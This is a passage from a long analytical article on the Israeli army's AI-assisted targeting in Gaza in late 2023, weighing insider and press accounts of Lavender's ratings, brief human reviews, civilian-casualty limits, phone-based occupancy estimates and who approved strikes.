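| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

At five hours per check, the work would have taken each soldier more than seven weeks of twelve-hour shifts. That supports the officer's claim that the army could not incriminate everyone in the old way. But at half an hour per check it would have taken about five shifts, and at three minutes, half a shift. The calculation overstates the army's capacity, since not all 300 were analysts and they also had to vet the Gospel's suggestions. But even if only a tenth of the 300 had been qualified, they could have spent several minutes on each person they checked and finished in a few weeks. B.'s day also suggests there was time, because sixty checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He must have spent the rest of his shift on other work that his superiors considered more urgent.

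This bears on the legal duty to take feasible precautions. It is hard to defend an officer who has time to read the available intelligence about a man but doesn't because nobody requires it.

Neustein's choice between Lavender and flattening also leaves out the option of bombing fewer junior operatives at home. The hostages are an uncertain argument for haste, since a badly checked strike could kill them too. It is also hard to blame foreign demands to finish the war for a rule that the army adopted two weeks into it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army itself accepts that haste causes errors, at least in complex operations such as the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when people have less time to understand what is in front of them.

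B. made a different argument, about temperament. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted statistics far more than he trusted a soldier whose friend had just been killed. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Neustein makes a similar point by comparing human targeting to racial profiling by American police. The argument is serious, and B. had watched those soldiers at work, but it supports using software to propose names more than it supports dropping the review. A vengeful analyst who chooses targets can add innocent people to a list, but one who can only reject names can at worst approve them all, which leaves the army no worse off than with the 20-second check. Using software also offers no protection against anger in the people who choose its cut-off or decide how far to trust it.

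The argument for focusing checking effort on senior commanders makes sense if the army's concern is wasting bombs. But a man wrongly marked as a target and his family lose as much whether the army mistook him for a brigade commander or a private. The expected military gain from killing a private is also much smaller, so there is less to justify the risk of a mistake.

B. said that Lavender had "proven itself", and its critics treat one error in ten as plainly unacceptable, but neither side has an error rate for human analysts. If exhausted officers working from case files also got one man in ten wrong, the approval would have reduced accuracy less than it seems. The army could have tested this by having two teams check the same sample independently. Equal accuracy would not have satisfied RUSI's Sylvia, who argues that positive identification needs corroboration from another kind of intelligence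 unless the software's certainty is close to 100%, and that the analyst and the commander must both understand how the software reached its result.

### The army's rule, and what officers did

The army says no such approval could have replaced the analyst. In April 2024 it told +972 Magazine that its systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst must still independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate. The same week, according to UPI, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote that "every intelligence target requires the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander". After the premiere of *NAZA*, the IDF repeated that only human personnel select and approve strikes.

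The insiders also say Lavender was an "auxiliary tool" before the test. The two sides disagree about whether that changed in late October 2023.

Most of the army's statements describe what its directives require. They don't address whether anyone suspended those directives during the first weeks of the war, or whether officers obeyed them. The army's position holds only if the rule was in force and officers followed it. If a superior suspended the requirement, B. was following orders, and the army's account of its rules is misleading for that period. If the requirement stayed in force and officers in the target rooms ignored it, B. was admitting to dozens of breaches a day, which his commanders either tolerated or failed to notice.

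The insiders' accounts suggest that somebody relaxed the rule. They mention a "protocol" and permission, and the *Post*'s sources remember a specific requirement dropping from two to one. The poorly trained soldiers described in the *Post* seem more likely to have broken the rule or never been taught it. Both may have happened, with the rule formally relaxed first and some units then becoming even laxer.

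The IDF's web page on its procedure cannot settle this, because it does not give the wording that applied in October 2023. It describes the "regulations in force" and says that the Intelligence Directorate updates the procedure as needed. The standard it gives is also looser for Lavender than for the Gospel. An analyst must explore the Gospel's suggestions "thoroughly", but for Lavender the page only rules out relying on the database alone. An officer under pressure could tell himself that a rating plus a male voice was more than the database alone. That would be a poor reading of the rule, since the requirement of an independent assessment should exclude it, but a minimum number of sources would have made it impossible.

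The version of the procedure in force that October, and any order suspending part of it, would show what the rule was. The report on the sample check would also help, since someone presumably received it. To learn whether officers followed the rule, an investigator would need the system's logs, which might record how long an officer kept a file open, whether he looked at the underlying intelligence, and whether he attached a second source.

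The share of marked men whom reviewers rejected would be especially useful evidence of how closely they checked. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports from the magazine's own sources that Lavender supplied a list of people "to be approved for assassination", so approval was a recognized step. If about one marked man in ten was a mistake and reviewers were examining the evidence, they should have rejected a good many. A rejection rate near zero would mean that they were passing on whatever they received. Ynet quotes defence sources as saying that the army disqualified hundreds of potential targets at the approval stages on grounds of proportionality. Those rejections are evidence that somebody considered the civilians nearby, but they don't show how often a reviewer concluded that the target himself was a civilian.

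### Where did the authority go?

A 20-second review leaves formal authority with the officer, who still approves the target. But an officer who can tell only whether a target is male has almost no influence over which men the army attacks, so someone or something else must have been deciding that.

About two weeks into the war, the army changed its rule for using Lavender's ratings. Nothing in the insiders' account suggests that the software itself changed then. It had been rating people all along, while analysts confirmed its ratings. Experts in law and AI warfare made the same point to +972 Magazine when they attributed the killing to concerted human decisions. The insiders themselves often name Lavender as the decision-maker, and said that officers treated its output "as if it were a human decision". For an individual man this was close to the truth, because his rating put him on the list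 and possibly nobody formed a view of whether he was a militant.

The approval also changed the effect of lowering the cut-off. Once analysts no longer had to investigate each name, a lower cut-off gave the air force more people to bomb instead of giving analysts more work. The person who approved the lists may not have foreseen this. Unless the approval applied to any cut-off, whoever lowered it on days when targets ran short had more power than anyone had meant to give them.

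Even so, whoever permitted the brief review held most of the authority. That decision removed the examination from tens of thousands of cases at once, and the person who made it could have reversed it the next day. If the insiders are right that the army knew about the 10% error rate, that person also accepted in advance that thousands of people would be misidentified, without knowing who they would be.

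The worst practice, at least, may have a less deliberate explanation. RUSI attributes the cursory checks to a likely mix of fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. These can shorten a review from an hour to a minute without anyone ordering it. An analyst who has seen the software be right fifty times will look less carefully at the fifty-first name. If so, the reviewers gave up their authority gradually, and their superiors are responsible mainly for not stopping them. This may well be what happened in the units that cut "all the work", but it is a weaker explanation of the general rule, because the insiders remember permission being given as a result of a test.

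## Who decided which ranks could be bombed at home and how many civilians could die?

An officer's 20-second approval only put a man on a list. In an earlier war, that might have had few consequences for a low-ranking fighter, because the army did not normally bomb such men at home with their families. The air force could have done very little with Lavender's list without two decisions the army made in October 2023. The army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a permitted target at home, and it raised the number of civilians it would accept killing along with each one.

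### From senior commanders to every rank

Israeli officers use the term "human target" for a person the army may kill in a private home even if civilians are around. +972 Magazine's sources said that before this war the term covered only senior commanders, whom the army marked very carefully to comply with the rule of proportionality. After 7 October the army extended it to every operative of the armed wing, whatever his rank or importance.

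Israel already regarded privates as lawful targets, but killing one gains the army too little to justify many civilian deaths, so it could not add privates to the category without also raising the civilian limit. With a limit of zero, the army could bomb hardly any privates' homes, because their families live there. Families often died together. According to UN figures that the magazine cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families, an average of between four and five people per family.

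The eligible group seems to have been wider than current members. A., the officer from a target room, said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". In October 2026 the Israeli daily Haaretz published interviews with four soldiers, some from intelligence and some who operated drones. The Palestinian Information Center's *من “نازا” إلى غرف القصف* (2026), a partisan outlet's Arabic summary of these interviews, reports that a drone operator described a category that included people with present or past links to Hamas. That is broader than Israel's stated legal position, since someone who left two years ago may neither belong to the armed wing nor take part in the fighting. The summary could have lost a qualification in translation, but A. had said much the same two years earlier.

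*İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, quotes another of the four, an intelligence soldier. He said the army knew almost nothing about Hamas at field level in October 2023 and had to start locating its members nearly from scratch. He also said the criteria for classifying someone as a terrorist quickly became looser. B. had described the same gap in the army's knowledge of junior operatives.

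In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF flatly denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. That denial covers the scale of the killing, not whether officers could bomb a junior operative's home. The IDF also says in the same reply that any member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, without mentioning rank.

### The orders of 7 and 8 October

The *New York Times* investigation of December 2024 gives the fullest account of how the rules changed. The order went out at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about three hours after Netanyahu had told the generals to bomb harder, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024). It gave mid-ranking officers new authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if this put up to 20 civilians at risk of death, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened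 rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The order also let them attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas before they had to wait until the militant was outside and alone.

According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, officers in earlier wars with Hamas could usually order a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk five deaths, and rarely ten. The new limit was twice the earlier maximum, and it applied to ordinary targets from the start.

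None of the summaries names the officer who signed the order. They attribute it to the army's leadership, and a senior officer told the *Times* that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. Yoav Gallant, then defence minister, said on 10 October that he had "released all the restraints" on the troops, but the order had been issued three days earlier. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, must at least have accepted the change, though he may not have drafted it. The army's lawyers probably accepted it too, since A. spoke of the international law department's "sweeping approval", but he was in a target room and may only have heard this from a superior.

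The army also limited the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*, from the American progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes the *Times* on an order of 8 October under which strikes could "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", and adds that this order removed a previous limit. Reuters reports only that the army removed a daily limit. The two accounts are compatible if the army set the limit of 500 first and removed it later. *Israel unleashed AI powered war of annihilation in Gaza investigation reveals*, a polemical summary of the same *Times* article, gives that sequence, which is more plausible because an order naming a maximum of 500 is itself a limit.

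A daily maximum of 500 would have allowed only 25 strikes at the full limit of 20. The air force was attacking about 540 targets a day at the time, so the average would have had to stay below one expected civilian death per target. Many targets may well have met that condition, since they included empty or evacuated buildings and sites in open country, but family homes would have used up the allowance quickly. Once the army dropped the daily maximum, its rules limited the deaths from each strike but not the number of strikes. If it had bombed all 37,000 people on Lavender's longest list with 20 civilians beside each of them, the rules would have permitted 740,000 deaths, almost a third of Gaza's population. Nobody planned this, and the air force could not have done it, but it shows that a limit per strike does little to restrain the total when the list of targets is that long.

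Strikes near schools and medical facilities still needed a senior commander's approval, but the *Times* found that commanders regularly gave it. On a few occasions the high command also approved strikes on Hamas leaders that it knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

The rules became tighter from November 2023. Reuters reports that the army halved the number of civilians it could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets, which would make the new limit ten. Even that limit was as high as the rare exceptions made in earlier wars. By then, the heaviest bombing was nearly over. Israel Hayom reports that the army fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined.

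### How far the insiders agree

*IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, from the American Jewish news agency JTA, says the *Times* report "confirms and deepens" what +972 Magazine and other Israeli media had published. The table compares their figures with Haaretz's.

| Account | Limit for junior operatives | Strikes on senior commanders | Changes during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine, April 2024 | 15 according to one source, 20 according to another | More than 100 civilian deaths authorized on several occasions | B.: 15, then five after a week, then higher again. A.: 20 for most of his service, then lower |
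| *New York Times*, December 2024 | 20, with approval from a mid-ranking officer | More than 100 civilians at risk on a few occasions | Halved for low-level targets from November 2023 |
| Haaretz, October 2026 | 20, without approval from outside the strike cell | An estimate of 250 to 300 for one strike, which the army denies | None reported |

People who worked in the system told all three newsrooms that an officer of modest rank could approve a strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians. +972 Magazine and the *Times* also both report that the army targeted junior operatives at home, accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some commanders, and later lowered the limits. The same insider could have spoken to more than one newsroom, and anyone interviewed after April 2024 could have read the number 20 in the press. But the *Times* also reviewed military records, including orders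 written in October 2023, which press coverage could not have influenced. Anadolu and n-tv's *Beschlossen, alle Gebäude über dem Tunnel zu zerstören* (2026) appear to repeat the Haaretz testimony rather than add new witnesses.

The accounts are much less consistent about timing. If B. is right, his unit's limit fell to five in mid-October, at least two weeks before the tightening that the *Times* describes, while A. was still working with 20. They may have served in different units. The general order set the maximum a mid-ranking officer could approve, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a commander had to go that high. According to JTA, some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, while five senior officers described the prevailing mood as "harbu darbu", slang for attacking without restraint. The army's leadership seems to have set the maximum, and commanders below it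 could apparently choose a stricter limit.

Haaretz's drone operator described a scale of expected civilian harm with levels at zero, five, ten, 20 and 40. He said a strike above the set limit went to higher ranks, up to the chief of staff. On this account, a strike cell with a limit of 20 could still carry out a strike with 25 expected deaths if a more senior officer agreed. This fits the army's statement to the *Times* that higher estimates of civilian harm may require approval from a higher rank.

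### How the army counts people it expects to kill

A civilian limit works only if somebody knows how many civilians are there. The NAZA figure for a strike is a forecast, and in simplified form planners obtain it by adding up, for every building that the weapon may damage,

(civilians present) × (share of them likely to die)

The second factor depends on the weapon, the angle of attack and the strength of the structure. If the total is too high, planners can choose a different bomb or strike time and recalculate.

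For junior operatives, the choice of bomb usually made this second factor high. Three of +972 Magazine's sources said the army used only unguided bombs to kill junior men marked by Lavender, to save the more expensive ones. C. said this usually meant "destroying the whole house on top of its occupants". One source said a junior man who lived in a high-rise was therefore safe, because hitting a single floor would have taken a more expensive weapon. The army replied that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate the release point to keep them precise, and that the clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. But the army could use mostly guided munitions overall and still use unguided ones on junior operatives, and precision does little to protect a family whose house is the target.

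The first factor is harder to know. The army watched individual buildings closely in earlier campaigns, but in this war, according to Reuters, it "often relied on a crude statistical model" based mainly on mobile phone use. +972 Magazine's sources likewise said that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household.

A witness in *NAZA* who used such a system told the directors, Ynet reports, that he had a map of the neighbourhood on a screen and could select a building to see how many people a strike might harm. He said the system held very detailed information about the residents of particular homes and apartments. The model could still have been crude, because even a good record of who lived in a building before the war doesn't show who was sleeping there after the army had ordered everyone to leave.

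A simple model of this kind starts with the number of registered residents and reduces it by the share of phones that have left the neighbourhood. In an invented neighbourhood of 100 houses with ten registered residents each, half of the phones have gone, so the model predicts five people per house. If the 500 people who stayed have all gathered in 20 of the houses, 25 to a house, the model is right about the neighbourhood's total but wrong about every house. Under a limit of 20, an officer relying on the model could approve a strike on any of the houses, although each occupied one is over the limit.

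The tracking system makes this error worse. Officers waited for a signal that a marked man had come home, and a man is more likely to come home to a house where people are staying. The average of five includes 80 empty houses that would never produce a signal, so the right estimate for a house that does is 25. A model that is accurate on average will therefore tend to underestimate the deaths in the houses that the army bombs, unless somebody corrects for this.

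The phone data also have faults. A phone with a flat battery looks the same as one whose owner has left, and small children have no phones. Some errors, such as counting an old phone that a family left behind, make estimates too high, but power cuts and crowded shelters were common in Gaza that autumn, and both make estimates too low.

Better surveillance of each building would have corrected many of these mistakes, but it would have taken more time. The army could also have learned how far off the model was by comparing its forecasts with the number of bodies after a few dozen strikes. But according to The Jerusalem Post, the *Times* found that the army often failed to review civilian harm after a strike.

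In the first days there may have been no count of civilians at all. B. said that his unit "attacked almost without considering collateral damage" in the week after 7 October, because it could not tell whether people were at home. He also gave 15 as the limit for that week, so the unit apparently had a limit but no reliable count to compare with it.

### More than a hundred deaths for one commander

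In its first investigation, in November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in an attack on a senior Hamas official had also risen, from dozens to hundreds.

The strike on Jabalia, a refugee camp in northern Gaza, on 31 October 2023 is the best-documented case. Its target was Ibrahim Biari, whom the army described as commander of Hamas's central Jabalia battalion. A soldier told Haaretz that intelligence placed Biari in a tunnel under several large buildings but did not show which one he was under. Commanders decided to bring down all the buildings above the tunnel and gave no warning, so that he could not escape. Another soldier who took part said the forecast was 250 to 300 deaths, so the strike needed the chief of staff's direct approval. He said an internal assessment later put the death toll at close to 250, based partly on Hamas figures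 that the army considered reasonably credible.

The army told Haaretz that it had replanned the strike several times to reduce the harm, that its estimates had not been in the hundreds, and that tunnels it had not known about caused more buildings to collapse. Public information allows a rough check. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, notes that the UN had registered more than 110,000 refugees in the camp's 1.4 square kilometres, and that the strike caused extensive destruction over at least 2,500 square metres. At the camp's average density, about 200 people would live in an area that size. The actual number could have been lower because some residents had gone south by then, or higher because a block of flats is more densely populated than the camp as a whole, which includes streets. Airwars, a London group that monitors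 civilian casualties, counted at least 126 civilians killed, 69 of them children.

Planners could therefore have reached an estimate below 100, but only if they assumed that most residents had left or that few of the buildings would fall. The second assumption is hard to accept because an Israeli spokesman said in 2023 that the air force had struck between the buildings to destroy the tunnels beneath, and that the collapse of buildings nearby "cannot be avoided". Unknown tunnels may have brought down more buildings than planners expected, but the army evidently expected some to fall. The army could end the disagreement about the estimate by publishing the strike file.

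Poor information about a commander's position also lowers the expected military gain in the proportionality calculation. If planners think they have an even chance of killing him, the expected gain is half the military value of his death, while the people in the buildings are no less likely to die. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* describes a method that officers called "tiling", in which aircraft dropped several 2,000-pound bombs across an area because nobody knew exactly where in the tunnels the commander was. In at least three major strikes, this killed scores of civilians and missed the target. According to the same article, the army kept in close contact with American officials about the expected casualties of such strikes. If so, there may be records of the forecasts in Washington.

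Lattimer concludes that Israel tolerated far more civilian deaths than the United States did in its war against Islamic State. For many years American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer had to seek higher approval or give up the strike. A former American deputy commander said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Lloyd Austin, who led US Central Command during part of that war, had to personally authorize strikes expected to kill 14 or 15 civilians or more.

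| Target | American value, as reported | Israeli limit in late 2023, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level commander or junior operative | Typically zero | 15 or 20 |
| Most senior targets | 30 for bin Laden | More than 100, for battalion or brigade commanders |

These numbers support Lattimer's statement that Israel accepted several times as many deaths as the Americans, but not another passage that puts the gap at "several orders of magnitude", since even 300 is only ten times 30. The comparison is also limited because American forces were fighting far from home, against an enemy that had not just killed nearly 1,200 of their citizens. The IDF told the *Times* that the war was "hardly comparable" to others and that such conditions affect which precautions are feasible. That may explain a higher tolerance for civilian deaths when the target is a commander directing an attack, but it is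 a weaker explanation when the targets are junior men at home, who by the insiders' account were often doing nothing military when the bomb fell.

### A ceiling or a standing permission?

The army told the *Guardian* that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm for each target, and that "such assessments are not made categorically". But two of +972 Magazine's sources said that the limit applied to all suspected junior militants, whatever their age or importance, with no case-by-case assessment.

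A preset number is compatible with individual assessment if officers use it as a ceiling, approving a strike only if the expected civilian deaths are within the limit and not excessive for that particular target. If officers use it as a standing permission, they only need to check that the expected deaths are within the limit. The written order could be the same in both cases. Suppose a man who guards a warehouse is at home with 18 relatives, and the limit is 20. An officer who treats 20 as a standing permission can approve the strike, but one who treats it as a ceiling still has to ask whether killing one guard justifies 18 other deaths, and should almost certainly refuse.

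American experience suggests that a limit on civilian deaths can turn into permission to cause them. According to Lattimer, the United States and its allies introduced their cut-off values partly because commanders under stress need rules they can apply quickly. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) dates the American system to 2001 to 2018. The Americans reportedly removed it from their doctrine after the siege of Mosul. One of the main concerns was that an upper limit obscured the separate duty to avoid or minimize any civilian harm, and critics feared that it could even work as a licence to kill. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) attributes the problem to the law itself, because "excessive" has no fixed meaning and is left to whoever interprets it. If an army publishes its number,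 others can at least see how it interprets the word.

Defenders of the army say critics have misunderstood why it estimates civilian harm. The Jerusalem Post argues that calculating collateral damage is not evidence that civilians were the target, since commanders must estimate the harm to weigh it against the military advantage and reduce it. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, adds that the estimates were inputs to decisions, not the decisions themselves. Col. A., the air force pilot, told Eichner that the whole purpose of the process is to put the truth and the moral dilemma directly in front of the person who decides. He described changing the size of a bomb, or first dropping a small warning munition on the roof (a "roof knock") to get people out.

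An army has to estimate civilian deaths to obey the rule of proportionality, and the practice is older than this war. In +972 Magazine's *‘We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules’*, former intelligence soldiers said that in earlier operations, too, the army often knew beforehand that it would kill civilians. But officers can use the same forecast to reduce deaths or to authorize them. Lattimer argues that civilian deaths a commander has forecast and accepted may be lawful, but are not accidents.

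The colonel's examples also come from a different kind of strike. He weighs the risk to a multistorey building against killing a Hamas brigade commander, the sort of case where individual judgement is most likely. He had not seen the film when he spoke and was responding to descriptions of it. The *Times* found that the army largely stopped using roof knocks early in the war. The *Jerusalem Post* points out that international law does not require them, but if they were rare, the colonel's account of how carefully pilots protect residents fits those months less well.

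The insiders' descriptions suggest that, at least in their units, officers treated the limit as permission to kill up to that number of civilians. B. said that when the limit fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because the unit could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. Officers therefore gave up strikes because of the limit, which supports the army's claim that estimates could stop an attack. But it also means that when the limit was 15, the presence of a whole family had not usually prevented a strike. If officers had been weighing each junior man's importance against his family, they would already have rejected many of those strikes, and lowering the limit would have made less difference.

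C. similarly said that for junior targets, the only question was whether the building could be attacked "in terms of collateral damage". Other sources said that the fixed number saved time and so sped up the mass production of targets. But a ceiling can save time only by ruling out some strikes early, and the strikes the army needed were the remaining ones, which still had to be assessed in full.

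The practice could be defended as more consistent than leaving each decision to a tired captain. If all privates are worth about the same to Hamas, the army could decide once, at a high level and with lawyers present, how many civilian deaths would be excessive for killing one, and officers could apply the answer. But the army would have to maintain that 20 civilian deaths are not excessive for one private, and the officers who did the work doubted that such men mattered much; one called them "garbage targets". This defence also leaves out the duty of precaution. An officer must ask whether he could kill a particular man later, elsewhere or with a smaller bomb, and no general rule can answer that in advance.

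The death tolls show that 20 deaths per strike was not typical. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023. Those strikes killed at least 2,040 people in total, but they hit a small share of the thousands of targets that the army attacked that month. Over roughly the first six weeks, about 15,000 Palestinians died and the army attacked a similar number of targets, an average of about one death per target. This average fits either use of the limit, because many targets had nobody in them. Strike files would distinguish the two uses if they showed how often officers refused to attack a junior man when the number of family members at risk was within the limit. Frequent refusals would support the army's account, while very few would support that of A., who said that in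 practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

### How many of the dead were fighters?

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database that named members of Hamas's and Islamic Jihad's armed wings. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, which was about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. A Common Dreams headline described this as five civilians among every six people killed.

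The army told the *Guardian* that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it didn't say which figures it meant or supply others. A stronger objection is that the calculation treats everyone the army could not name as a civilian. Troops kill some fighters whom nobody identifies, and some bodies remain in collapsed tunnels. But even if the army had killed twice as many fighters as it could name, about two-thirds of the dead would still be civilians. The ministry's total probably leaves out some of the dead too, since it cannot easily count those still under rubble.

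The database is valuable because the army made it for its own use, but it is only indirect evidence of the limits in October 2023. It covers 19 months, during which the rules changed several times, and includes people killed by ground troops as well as from the air. It gives an average of about five civilians killed for each named fighter, well below the 20 that officers could accept for a junior operative. Before the war, though, officers could risk five civilian deaths only sometimes.

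## Who made the final decision on each strike, and could they refuse?

Even when a man's rating was above the cut-off and his household was within the civilian limit, somebody still had to order the strike. The army says an operational commander always made that decision and was free to refuse. The insiders say earlier rules had settled most of the questions before any commander saw the case. The steps between Lavender's list and the bombing of a junior operative in the autumn of 2023 show who could have stopped a strike and when.

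### Into the tracking system

A name on Lavender's list had no effect until someone copied it into Where's Daddy? or another of the army's tracking systems. According to +972 Magazine's sources, these systems at first followed several thousand people, including the members of the Nukhba (Hamas's elite force), Hamas's anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Those groups were fairly specific, and a commander could explain why each man belonged in one, but within weeks the army had added tens of thousands more people. One source said officers copied and pasted names from the lists, then waited to see whom they could kill, and called this method "broad hunting".

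A source who added about 1,200 people on his own initiative said relatively low-ranking officers could make these additions. He did not give a rank or mention anyone reviewing his choice. At the average pace of the first 35 days, striking 1,200 targets would take nearly three days. He did not order the strikes, but he decided whose return home would set off an alert. The same access would have let an officer leave out doubtful names.

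### A phone near a house

The army's surveillance systems could automatically link people in Gaza to their family houses. When a tracked man seemed to have entered his house, the software alerted a targeting officer, who marked it for bombing. "We didn't go through them one by one," B. said.

The *New York Times* describes a similar method without naming the tool. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and, when the two roughly matched, flagged and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to find out whether they had located a wanted militant. This involves more human work than B. remembered. At least eight officers told the newspaper that practice varied between units, which probably explains the difference.

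In both versions, the signal shows only where a phone is, and a cell-tower location can place it in the next neighbourhood. Intelligence officers had much better ways to find out who was in a house. They could hack the target's phone and listen to the people around it, and in some cases tell how many floors he had climbed and which way he was facing. They could also trace the phones of the building's other known residents, which might take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the *Times* that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly with low-ranking militants early in the war.

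### The estimate and the bomb

The next step was to calculate the number of civilians in the house. +972 Magazine's sources said it was so automatic that it sometimes produced fractions of a person. According to the *Times*, the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few city blocks in size, for the phone-based model behind the calculation.

The air force should have rechecked these figures but did not always do so. In November and December, its analysts urged colleagues to use drones more, but according to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. From November, senior American special operations officers also warned their Israeli counterparts about the same model.

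The military official who described the seven stages of targeting to i24NEWS said that operational staff outside intelligence choose the weapon. For junior targets, the insiders describe a standing rule to use only unguided bombs, to save the guided ones. Two officers told the *Times* that by November, after weeks of heavy use of one-ton bombs, the air force was running short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. American intelligence estimated that about 45% of the munitions dropped on Gaza were unguided, according to a December 2023 press report cited by +972 Magazine. By that estimate, a narrow majority were guided, which is consistent with the army's statement that most were.

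Planners could skip a strike if the rule made it impractical, as they did when the target lived in a high-rise. A guided bomb would not always have saved the target's neighbours. On 10 October 2023 the air force killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at his siblings' home with a one-ton guided bomb. The bomb flattened five apartments, and his brother said that 20 relatives died with him. Before bombing al-Najjar's house in 2014, the army had telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The order of 7 October 2023 made such roof warnings optional. They would also have been hard to combine with a tracking system meant to catch a man indoors.

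### Who gave the approval

The same order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes within the civilian limit. None of the accounts specifies the exact ranks. One of +972 Magazine's sources claimed to have personally authorized the bombing of "hundreds" of junior operatives' homes. CNN interviewed a reservist, Ofer Ziv, who had sat in a war room watching silent footage of airstrikes he ordered. The army called his claims about targeting baseless.

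The +972 source was an intelligence officer, and the army says that intelligence officers do not approve strikes. The source may have meant approving the man as a target, which is an earlier step. But the army's term "operational commander" doesn't specify a rank, so it would cover an officer in a strike cell who was authorized to approve strikes under the October order. The army's statement that a commander approved every strike could then be true even if that commander was fairly junior and sat close to the analysts.

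The official who spoke to i24NEWS said that a witness in *NAZA* had probably confused an authorization threshold with permission to kill a certain number of civilians. The distinction is fair, but if the threshold is 20, an officer who expects 20 civilian deaths or fewer can approve the strike without asking a superior. The distinction also doesn't show how much thought the officer gave to that decision.

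One defense of delegation is that it allowed more time for each decision. At 429 targets a day, a single commander approving every strike around the clock would have had just over three minutes for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have had more than half an hour. The army has not said how many officers could approve strikes.

### Bombing a house after the man had left

B. said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked. A man who came home at 10 p.m. therefore had seven hours to leave again. Eight officers told the *Times* that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike.

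A source told +972 Magazine that his team located a target at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., but the man had already moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were still in the building. The *Times* reports a strike in mid-November 2023 on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. The money changer survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women. Both accounts involve a seven-hour gap, so they may describe the same strike.

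Another source told the magazine that he had "many times" attacked a house whose target was not at home, and three sources said they had witnessed this happen. Officers sometimes confirmed the target's location again, but at other times it was enough that he had been there in the last few hours.

A simple model shows how quickly a sighting loses its value. If a man has the same chance *h* of leaving in any hour, the chance that he is still at home after *t* hours is

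(1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h* were 5%, an invented figure, he would still be there after one hour in 95% of cases, but after seven hours in only 70%. In the earlier hypothetical example, 81% of strikes were aimed at the right man. If those strikes came seven hours after the signal, the right man would be at home in only about 57% of all strikes. The real rate may be lower at night, when people sleep, or higher when bombs are falling nearby. Whatever the rate, checking the phone again shortly before the strike would have avoided most of this loss of accuracy.

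Abraham and Szor say the target was absent in many cases and conclude that "the killing itself was the point". That conclusion doesn't follow, because an officer who wanted to kill only the militant, but was too rushed to check that he was there, would have missed him just as often.

Nobody outside the army knows how often this happened, and the army may not know either. Insiders told +972 Magazine that the army had dropped its usual check after a strike when the target was a junior man marked by AI. The air force told them whether the building had blown up, and they moved on without knowing who had died. In its reply to the film, which Ben Kimon reproduces, the army says that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result. Both accounts could be accurate if there were thousands of strikes on junior men.

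### The army's account of the decision

The army's position is strongest on what happens after the analysts finish. According to the official who spoke to i24NEWS, lawyers independent of the planners can impose conditions or send a plan back. The commander may then approve, restrict or reject the strike. "Analysts don't sit at his table," the official said. The army can still change or cancel the strike based on fresh surveillance just before it. Separating analysts from the commander's decision helps because an analyst who has hunted a man for weeks may overrate the importance of killing him.

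Ynet's *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes* quotes planners from Nahalat Binyamin, an air force project with more than 100 staff that plans attacks on high-value targets. Col. S., a reservist who holds a key post there, says they work out how many people would die if the target were in a different room, or if confidence in the intelligence fell from 100% to 87%. The planners send the results to senior officers for approval. A senior planner, Maj. R., says he might warn his superiors that a strike is likely to kill more than ten civilians. Sensitive strikes need approval from the air force commander, the regional commander or the chief of staff. Legal advisers are always present in the project's rooms and in the command and divisional operations rooms. Zlochin says about 100 military lawyers were sent to review strikes within hours of the Hamas attack, twice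 the figure that Mimran accepted for Southern Command.

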